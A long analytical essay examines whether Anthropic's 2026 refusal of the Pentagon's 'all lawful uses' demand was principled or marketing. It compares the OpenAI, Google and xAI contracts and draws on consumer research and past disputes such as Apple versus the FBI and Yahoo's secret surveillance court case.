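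The research group Epoch AI (2026) and the pollster Ipsos surveyed American adults three times in March and April, and the share who said they had used Claude in the past week went from 3.0% to 4.4% and then 4.3%. Claude was the only AI service in the survey with a statistically significant rise, though the result only just passed a lenient, one-sided test. A gain of 1.3 points is large for a product that 3% of people use, but far too small to change the average American's opinion of Anthropic much. This is probably why the download figures and the trust survey seem to disagree.

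### Boycotts, buycotts and share prices

Anthropic's executives could also have learned from earlier companies that took sides. In *Corporate Sociopolitical Activism and Firm Value* (2020), Yashoda Bhagwat and colleagues studied 293 public stands by 149 companies. They compared each company's share price just after the announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movements. On average investors reacted badly, though the loss was well under 1% of the company's value. Investors reacted worse when the stand clashed with the views of lawmakers or the company's customers or employees, and when the company took action instead of only making a statement.

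By those findings, Anthropic's refusal looked like a bad risk, because it was an action, lost the company a contract, and angered the party in power. But most of the stands in the study were about subjects such as immigration or gay rights, which had little to do with what the companies sold, so investors could see them as a distraction from making money. Anthropic's dispute was about its own product, and its investors had bought shares in a company that already advertised its caution.

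Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do, but *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used household purchase records to measure what customers did. In July 2020 the head of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy more. The boycott dominated social media and the news, but Goya's sales rose by 22%. Most of the increase came from first-time buyers in strongly Republican counties, and it disappeared within three weeks. Even if sales had stayed 22% higher for all three weeks, Goya would have gained only about 1.3% of a year's sales.

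In *The Effects of CEO Activism*, Young Hou and Christopher Poliquin used mobile phone location data to count visits to stores of retail chains whose chief executives publicly supported gun control in 2019. Visits fell modestly and temporarily in conservative areas relative to liberal ones. These retailers lost some conservative shoppers, whereas Goya gained from its controversy. The difference may be due to how easily shoppers could act on their views. A Republican who had never bought Goya could add a cheap can of beans to the shopping, while many of Goya's regular customers were used to the brand and had no obvious substitute. A conservative who disliked a retailer's politics could often drive to another store.

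Like a can of Goya beans, Claude was easy to try, because anyone could download it for free. But its new users may have been more valuable than Goya's, because a paid subscription renews until the customer cancels it, and someone who tries Claude out of sympathy may find it useful and keep using it. In Epoch AI's surveys, the share of adults using Claude had hardly fallen by the last round in April, well past the three weeks it took Goya to lose its gain.

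This research offers little evidence about business customers, who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. A company that has built Claude into its software can't switch as easily as a shopper can change brands of beans, because it has to test a replacement, renegotiate contracts and retrain staff. That makes both boycotts and buycotts less likely. Digiday also reported purchasing data from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, showing that 56% of organizations that paid for generative AI were using Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. But most of that year came before the dispute, and a business can pay both Anthropic and OpenAI.

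### When people believe a company means it

Customers will reward a stand less if they think it is for show. Karen Becker-Olsen, Andrew Cudmore and Ronald Paul Hill tested this in *The Impact of Perceived Corporate Social Responsibility on Consumer Behavior* (2006). They varied whether a company's good cause fitted its business, whether its motive seemed to be profit, and whether it acted before or after a problem arose. A cause that fitted poorly hurt the company whatever its motive, and one that fitted well still hurt it if people thought the company was after profit. People's opinion of the company improved only when the cause fitted its business and the company had acted before a problem arose.

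Anthropic's red lines fit its business and had been in its policy for two years. But most people first heard of them when the company was responding to an ultimatum, so they may have looked like a reaction to it. Anthropic therefore had good reason to keep telling reporters that the red lines predated the ultimatum.

A company may also seem more honest if it admits that it benefits. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found that people distrusted companies that claimed purely public-spirited motives when they obviously stood to gain, and that acknowledging the gain reduced the distrust. Amodei does this when he describes a "race to the top," which openly assumes that safety can be profitable. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz found that a company seemed more hypocritical when it announced its principles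 before violating them than when the bad behavior came first. A company with strong safety branding therefore risks harsher judgment if people notice a lapse, though they may not. Digiday pointed out that Anthropic loosened one of its safety commitments in the same week that the public was praising it for its stand against the Pentagon.

Most experiments that directly test whether sacrifice makes people seem sincere involve individuals, not companies. In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (2009), Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found that people thought an apology was more sincere if the person apologizing had given something up to make it. If the same is true of companies, Hegseth made Anthropic look more sincere by punishing it.

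*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) examined a case closer to the AI industry. The researchers asked 401 Americans to imagine a health insurer that either claimed to use AI or claimed not to. Participants then learned that the insurer had covered less of their bills than they had expected, and whether it had used AI to calculate the amount. They rated the company from 1 to 7.

| What the insurer said and did | Attitude | Intention to renew |
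|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, and didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it didn't use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Said it didn't use AI, and didn't | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Falsely claiming to use AI made no significant difference compared with using it openly. Falsely denying AI use, compared with truthfully denying it, worsened attitudes by 0.97 standard deviations and lowered the intention to renew by 0.78, both large effects by the usual conventions in psychology. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of betrayal.

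However, the lying insurer had also used AI on the customer's claim, and the honest one hadn't. A fairer test of the lie is to compare the two insurers that used AI, one secretly and one openly. The difference in attitude then shrinks from 1.27 points to 0.37, and the difference in intention to renew from 1.11 to 0.09. Much of the large effect may be dislike of an insurer that lets AI decide what it will pay.

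The experiment is still relevant to the red lines, because a company that promises restraint is also denying that it does something people dislike. If Anthropic secretly allowed mass surveillance, its customers would probably react more like the deceived policyholders than like people who had heard an exaggerated advertisement. But the participants learned the truth for certain, which Anthropic's customers seldom can, and they only said what they would do. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* also relies on what people say. Safety guardrails came first, at 44%, among the things people said would increase their trust in AI. Yet Americans' use of chatbots kept rising while their trust in AI companies fell, so many people evidently use products they don't trust.

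The public is skeptical of the whole industry's motives. In Laughlin's May survey of 1,048 adults, only 13% agreed that American AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". A company that could persuade people it was the exception would have an advantage. The experiments suggest it could do this by choosing a cause close to its business, adopting it early, admitting that the company benefits and accepting a visible loss. An insincere company could do all of this as easily as a sincere one, so success in persuading the public is poor evidence of what executives believe.

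### Recruitment

Anthropic's critics also say that it uses safety to attract engineers, who are scarce and expensive. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 524 AI researchers that Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in 2021, found overwhelming opposition to fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to other military uses, such as logistics. Anthropic's position, which allowed most military work but not fully autonomous weapons, was close to what many of its potential recruits already thought.

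Engineers were also moving to Anthropic before the dispute. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. A reputation for safety may have contributed, but so may the prospect of owning shares in a fast-growing company, and the figures don't show how much each mattered. Researchers could test this directly by offering AI engineers pairs of jobs that differ in pay and in the employer's safety record, and measuring how much salary they would give up for a better record.

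The closest experiment involved much more casual work than a job at an AI company. For *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), Vanessa Burbano hired people through an online platform and told some of them where the employer stood on a divisive political issue. Those who disagreed did less work, while those who agreed did not do measurably more. Anthropic's employees had chosen a company known for caution, so its strongest staffing motive for taking a stand may have been to avoid losing the people it already had.

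eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reported that more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging their employers to take the same position as Anthropic. Signing such a letter is different from applying for a job at Anthropic, and 300 people are a tiny part of Google's workforce. But a laboratory can depend heavily on a few dozen researchers, so a stand that attracted even some of the signers could have been worth more to Anthropic than a week at the top of the App Store.

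## How OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the same Pentagon demand

Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon similar to Anthropic's of July 2025, with the same maximum value. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to brief the Pentagon on the risks of their own products. Because the companies had similar terms before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", the competitors' answers to that demand help show how much choice Anthropic had.

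Claude was the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems until February 2026. On February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in those systems for all lawful purposes, and mentioned no exceptions. The deal gave Hegseth a possible replacement for Claude. It is little evidence either way on the marketing charge, because xAI had no reputation for caution to protect.

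### OpenAI's agreement

Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), published on February 27. Late that night, hours after Trump and Hegseth had acted against Anthropic, he announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports his claim that the deal reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force". The second principle is looser than Anthropic's because an officer can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target.

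The next day, OpenAI published its main contract clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed both of Anthropic's red lines and added a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said other laboratories had weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

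OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It would keep "full discretion" over its safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work with the government, and OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

This is a good argument, because Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the red lines. A looser rule may prevent more abuse than a strict one if the company can check whether it is being followed. But monitoring software can only enforce the rules the company gives it, and outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI's works. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract before giving it to The Intercept.

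The government defended the blacklisting partly by warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude, or that what the D.C. Circuit majority called "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Yet by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had agreed to let OpenAI run and update safety software on a system in use, which is more control than Anthropic had over its finished models. The Pentagon was probably less worried about technical control than about who would decide which uses were acceptable, or about Anthropic itself.

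### A ban on a use and a ban on illegal uses

Suppose an agency buys the location records of millions of Americans from data brokers and asks an AI model who attended a protest. The government has often claimed that buying and analyzing such data in bulk is legal (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Anthropic's contract prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" (appeals court opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny), so it would rule this out even if the law allowed it.

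OpenAI's first contract allowed "all lawful purposes". It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but only to the extent that a list of existing surveillance laws already did. If government lawyers decided that those laws allowed the government to buy such information, the contract would allow it too. A ban on illegal uses doesn't prohibit anything new, but it still has some value because it lets the company cancel the contract if the customer breaks the law.

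The weapons clause has the same limitation. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't apply where human control isn't required, and the Pentagon writes the department policy itself. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published clauses give a date for only one policy, a 2023 directive cited for its testing requirements, and none for the laws or policies on human control.

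OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the cloud-only arrangement rules out. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected, which could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center.

Customers and employees objected to the deal immediately, and Altman asked Emil Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The new text explicitly covers personal data bought from companies, so it prohibits something the government considers legal. It is broader than Anthropic's restriction in one way, because it omits the word "mass" and could cover the surveillance of a single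 person.

The word "intentionally" could be a large loophole. American intelligence agencies may process citizens' data they collect "incidentally", for example while spying on foreigners. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the wording was a "get out of jail free card". Altman also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the models without a further change to the contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said he did not believe the contract contained that provision. However, he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

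| Company | Position on classified use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" on February 26 | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if legal |
| xAI | Accepted all lawful uses by February 23 | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported |
| OpenAI | Accepted all lawful purposes on February 27; amended in March | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control |
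| Google | Accepted "any lawful government purpose" in late April | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance; no veto | "Should not" be used without human oversight; no veto |

Anthropic may have turned down something close to OpenAI's first wording. On the eve of the deadline, it told Fortune that the Pentagon's latest "compromise" came with "legalese" that would let officials ignore the safeguards "at will". A Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic could have had a deal like OpenAI's but had "personal vendettas", and that the amendment showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

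The amendment suggests that the Pentagon was willing to restrict surveillance more than it had in its last offer to Anthropic. But OpenAI had more bargaining power than Anthropic had, because the Pentagon had just banned its main supplier of classified AI and the public reaction was putting the replacement deal at risk. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have helped OpenAI get better terms.

### Amodei's "safety theater" memo

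On the night of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 Anthropic employees. The Information published its contents on March 4. Amodei called OpenAI's deal "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, and described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". In a passage quoted by NDTV, he wrote that OpenAI had accepted the terms mainly because "they cared about placating employees", whereas Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses".

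Amodei was accusing OpenAI of using its safety position as marketing. He had read the Pentagon's drafts, so he knew better than most people where the wording was weak, and OpenAI closed one of the gaps three days later. But he could not know why Altman had signed, and he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. His "80%" figure was also a guess, because nobody had yet seen OpenAI's monitoring at work.

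Anthropic's critics also found a useful quotation in the memo. Amodei told his staff that the public and the media "see us as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)". The D.C. Circuit cited this in its April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), as evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic refused for financial gain, because Amodei wrote it after the publicity had begun. A chief executive whose company had just lost its government business would want to give staff some good news, whatever his reasons for refusing.

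On March 5, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone, saying he had written it within hours of the announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not say whether he still thought OpenAI's safeguards were mostly theater. Nolan reported that the memo had annoyed even some of Anthropic's supporters because it called OpenAI's staff "gullible" when many of them had signed letters backing Anthropic. Altman replied indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI answered the criticism of its safeguards mainly with its published clauses and the amendment. Altman also conceded that rushing the deal out on a Friday had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

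### Google's agreement and the employee protests

Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". News of the agreement came out hours after more than 560 employees published a letter urging its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Over 600 people eventually signed the letter, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

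Google's classified contract reportedly includes a statement that Gemini "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but also bars Google from vetoing the military's lawful decisions. These details come from Particle News, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, and the government had not released the contract by September. If they are accurate, Google stated a preference but agreed that it could not enforce it. Of the three competitors' agreements, this one best fits Amodei's description of "safety theater", although he wrote the memo containing that phrase two months before Google signed.

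In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The news came out only in April, so Google got no immediate publicity for withdrawing. That makes the withdrawal better evidence of principle than a public refusal would have been, though much less money was at stake than in Anthropic's case. Google might also have doubted that it would win, or wanted to avoid trouble with its staff.

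In 2018, employee protests persuaded Google to drop a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Fortune (2026) contrasts that success with the failure of the April letter. OpenAI's employees seem to have had more influence. Palazzolo's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* describes how current and former staff criticized the February deal on social media and the company announced its amendment on the Monday night. People were also uninstalling ChatGPT in large numbers that weekend, so staff criticism was not the only pressure on the company.

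The protests, like the February letter and the employees' court brief, show that the red lines appealed to engineers across the industry. Keeping staff happy was therefore a reason for Google and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, to refuse the Pentagon's demand. Neither Google nor OpenAI refused, which suggests that employees' approval was not enough by itself to outweigh the demand. It may have mattered more at Anthropic, where more of the staff had joined because of safety.

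### The companies' positions in late 2026

The Pentagon went on adding suppliers. On May 1 it announced agreements with several companies but not Anthropic. One of them, Reflection AI, had not yet announced a commercial product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, also had a contract. On August 31, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael, who had led the break with Anthropic and so had reason to praise its replacements, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake. He said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

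OpenAI kept its red lines, but its explanation makes them look less like Anthropic's. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, repeats the company's three restrictions and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. It says companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", which is close to Michael's argument that Congress should set the limits.

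The detailed principles that OpenAI published with that statement do not rule out using its models for targeting. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People may decide in advance what kind of target a system can attack, where and for how long. Within those limits, a weapon could apparently find and strike a target without anyone approving the strike, which Anthropic's red line forbids. By July the two companies' positions on weapons differed, although Altman's February memo had suggested they were the same.

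One version of OpenAI's contract, among the documents released in September, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the language. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, but the lawyer's reversal is a good reason to leave open whether the signed contract included the language. If OpenAI's account is right, it deserves some credit for resisting the Pentagon on a safety term when the public wasn't watching.

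In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI still barred the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Her appointment could help OpenAI enforce its limits, because she knows how the Pentagon works, but it could also make the company more sympathetic to the Pentagon's view of those limits.

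### Why the companies answered differently

Three competitors accepted versions of the term that Anthropic refused, so Anthropic was not doing what any AI company would have done. But the competitors decided under different conditions. xAI agreed before anyone had seen how the government would punish a refusal. OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon was losing access to Claude, and Google signed after two months of watching what happened to Anthropic.

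Critics can explain the different answers by commercial interest alone. Anthropic had the most safety branding to protect, so it had more to lose than its competitors by giving in. xAI had no such reputation. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and few people choose ChatGPT because they think OpenAI is the most cautious developer. But the companies' answers would also have differed in this way if Anthropic's founders built a safety company because they believed in safety, so comparing their answers doesn't show which explanation is right.

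Anthropic's defenders reply that its competitors could have had the same publicity but didn't value it enough to refuse. Altman had the best opportunity, because he had already endorsed the red lines and Axios thought the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if other leading companies joined him. By refusing as well, he could have shared the credit and probably made it harder for the government to punish either company. He signed instead, and many of his customers left. Google's decision is even better evidence for the defenders. By April its executives had seen Claude reach the top of the App Store and Judge Lin suspend most of the penalties, yet they still took the contract. If refusing had been an obviously good way to win customers, at least one of these companies would probably have tried it.

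The defenders' argument is weaker if most of the publicity goes to the first company to refuse. The competitors may also have had more to lose from angering the government. SpaceX depends on government contracts, and OpenAI's president was a major donor to a pro-Trump group. Anthropic had less political goodwill to protect, since the White House's AI adviser had publicly attacked it months earlier. According to The Decoder, Amodei claimed in the leaked memo that the administration was punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty. If he was right, Anthropic might have stayed out of favor even after signing, and so had less to lose by refusing than its competitors did.

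## Earlier technology companies that resisted governments

Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, so nobody knows yet how long it will hold its position. Apple, Yahoo and Google resisted the US government years earlier, so we can compare what they said at the time with what they did later. The comparison is most relevant to the charge of selection, which implies that a company will keep to a principle only until doing so hurts its business.

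### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and wounded 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's iPhone, which belonged to his employer, the county health department. The department agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help, which would require it to write software that turned off the erase function and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

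Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, responded the same day with an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). He wrote that Apple had given the FBI the data it held and advice from its engineers, but that the new software would be like a master key, able to unlock any iPhone in someone's possession.

Three days later, prosecutors wrote in the US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) that Apple seemed to be refusing in order to protect its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". The Los Angeles Times (2016) described the filing as aimed as much at public opinion as at the judge. The accusation also had a legal purpose, because a court using the All Writs Act has to consider how much its order would burden the company. The prosecutors argued that only the direct costs of complying counted, not damage to Apple's reputation.

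They had reason to expect that argument from Apple. In October 2015, in a New York case about another locked iPhone, Apple had told the judge that extracting the data would probably harm its business and reputation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Yet in its published answers to customers' questions about the San Bernardino case, Apple replied to the marketing charge with "Absolutely not. Nothing could be further from the truth." That denial was too strong, given the New York filing. Apple evidently expected compliance to hurt its business, although it may have had other reasons for refusing.

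Apple also denied that it had advertised its phones' ability to keep the police out. Its head of advertising, Robert Ferrini, swore that none of its roughly 1,793 advertisements since late 2014 had done so (quoted in Elmer-DeWitt, 2016, *About Those 1,793 Apple Ads That Don't Mention Encryption*). That may well be true, but prosecutors had found a 2014 page on Apple's website where the company wrote, "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode", and added that it therefore could not carry out warrants for data on its newer phones. Comparing itself with competitors on its own website was marketing, even if Apple did not pay to place the comparison elsewhere.

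Elmer-DeWitt thought the government's accusation was unfair but had "a grain of truth". He borrowed the term "strategy credit" from Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who uses it for an easy decision that makes a company look good beside rivals with more to lose. Apple made most of its money from expensive hardware, so it could promise not to build advertising profiles of its customers. Google could not have made the same promise without giving up most of its revenue.

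Apple's dispute with the FBI was a poor case to choose if the company wanted public approval. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Republicans and Democrats answered almost identically, and the only group with a majority for Apple was independents who leaned Democratic. MarTech's *Pew Survey* reported that even iPhone owners favored unlocking by 47% to 43%. KPBS's *Poll* (2016) noted that Pew had asked about unlocking the phone, but the court had only ordered Apple to help the FBI get past the erase function. A more exact question might have changed the figures, though probably not in Apple's favor, since it would have made the request sound smaller. Pew also did not survey Apple's customers in other countries, who had less reason to want the FBI to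 have a way into their phones.

Apple may not have wanted a public fight. The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted in mirimir's forum thread *Tim Cook* (2016), that Apple had asked the FBI to file its request under seal, but the government made it public. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and seem to have known a lot about Cook's reaction, so they may have been on Apple's side. If they were right, the government itself made the dispute public and then accused Apple of performing for an audience.

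The case ended without a ruling. Just before the hearing in March, the government told Pym it might have found another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped its request because the method had worked. Apple had paid its lawyers and put up with hostile polls and a call for a boycott from Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. It never had to choose between obeying a final order and being punished for contempt, so nobody learned what penalties it would have accepted to keep refusing.

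### Encrypted backups, China and Britain

Cook wrote in his letter that Apple had put customers' data out of its own reach because "the contents of your iPhone are none of our business". That was true of data on the phone, but Apple held the keys to the copies that many customers kept in iCloud, its online storage service. The FBI had already obtained Farook's iCloud backups up to October 19, 2015.

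Apple did not close this gap until the end of 2022, when it began to introduce Advanced Data Protection, UNB reported. This optional setting encrypts backups, photos and notes so that only the customer's devices can read them. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had planned something similar years earlier and dropped it after the FBI objected, though Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason. Apple also had a commercial reason to wait, because it cannot help customers recover data if it doesn't hold the keys. For almost seven years after the San Bernardino dispute, Apple could hand over much of what it had refused to help the FBI get from the phone.

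A local company called GCBD operates iCloud in mainland China, and customers' photos and documents stay on servers inside the country, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple made this arrangement in 2018 to comply with Chinese law. It fits a narrow reading of Cook's letter, in which he said that Apple obeys valid legal demands and objected to an American order he considered unlawful, but it fits badly with his larger theme that customers need protection from governments that want their data. China was one of Apple's biggest markets, so refusing there would have cost far more than refusing the FBI did. The case strongly supports critics who accuse companies of choosing which government demands to resist.

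Britain's demand was more like the FBI's. In January 2025 the government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered the data of Apple users worldwide, including those who had turned on Advanced Data Protection. The Washington Post revealed the order in February, and Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

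Computer Weekly wrote that Apple withdrew the encryption feature "rather than comply". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that by withdrawing it Apple had "effectively complied". Both descriptions are fair. Apple did not build a secret way into an encrypted service, so it can still say, as it told British customers, that it has "never built a backdoor or master key". But without the feature, Apple holds the keys to ten kinds of British customers' data, including backups and photos, and can be made to use them, which gives the government much of what it wanted. Apple also lost little money by withdrawing the feature, because it was free and few people choose a phone for it.

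Apple's lawsuits are better evidence that it cares about the principle. It challenged the first notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. That challenge ended in October 2025, after the Trump administration had objected and Britain had replaced the worldwide notice with one limited to British users. Apple could have stopped there, because its American customers were safe and the diplomatic dispute was over, but it brought a second challenge, which the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) reported in August. The lawsuit was poor advertising, because the law prevented Apple from explaining its case in public, as Reuters reported in *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* (The Jerusalem Post). Apple also had a commercial reason to sue, since other governments would probably copy a successful British demand. The tribunal confirmed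 on November 19, 2026, that the notice existed, and it expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful.

### Yahoo's fight in a secret court

Yahoo's resistance is the clearest test of whether companies resist governments for publicity, because the public could not know about it. In 2007, after a change in the law let the government demand customers' information from online services, Yahoo refused and went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret. Yahoo argued that the program violated the Fourth Amendment because officials could collect information without showing probable cause to a judge (*Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*, The Christian Science Monitor).

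In 2008 the US government threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 for every day it refused to comply. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that the fine would have doubled each week. Yahoo could easily have paid the first week's $1.75 million, but after twelve weeks the total would have reached about $7.2 billion, roughly its entire 2008 revenue. Yahoo lost its case and complied, then appealed and lost again.

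The public did not know about Yahoo's dispute in 2008, so customers could not reward the company for refusing or leave it for giving in, and nobody accused it of marketing. In the terms of the earlier model, the commercial gain from refusing (G) was close to zero, and most of the cost of yielding (Y) was absent too. Yahoo could have complied quietly, as other companies did, and avoided the legal fees and the risk of a fine.

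Yahoo did have other commercial reasons to resist. Customers might have sued if a court had later found the program illegal. A win would also have spared Yahoo the expense of answering similar demands for years. Its cooperation could also have become public, and its executives knew how that could damage a company's reputation. Yahoo was already under attack in 2007 for giving the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, Shi Tao. These reasons are weaker than the prospect of immediate praise, but a purely commercial company might have found them sufficient for a lawsuit that its lawyers thought they could win. They would not have justified paying fines that doubled every week, and Yahoo did not choose to pay them.

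The publicity came six years later, in September 2014, when the court released about 1,500 pages of documents. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote in a post that the company had "refused to comply with what we viewed as unconstitutional and overbroad surveillance" (quoted in Feeney, *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government data demands*, 2014). Yahoo had asked for the release in 2013, after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much data technology companies were giving the government (The Next Web, *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US*, 2014). By then the case was valuable to Yahoo because it showed that the company had not cooperated willingly, but nobody at Yahoo could have foreseen Snowden's disclosures in 2007.

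The secrecy limited what Yahoo could achieve. With the court's permission, officials showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. A public refusal can attract allies, as Anthropic's did, but these companies could not discuss Yahoo's defeat with each other or with their customers.

Yahoo's later record is much less impressive. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence officials, and that its executives had decided not to fight the demand, partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was accurate, Yahoo's secret resistance under an earlier chief executive, though probably sincere, did not predict what the company would do seven years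 later. The defeat of 2008 may have taught Yahoo that resistance was pointless, or the new management may have cared less.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's dispute is closer to Anthropic's because it was about a sale. Google was supplying some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and the company decided not to renew the contract.

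That June Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes from screenshots. Google promised not to build weapons, surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, or technology whose purpose contravened human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

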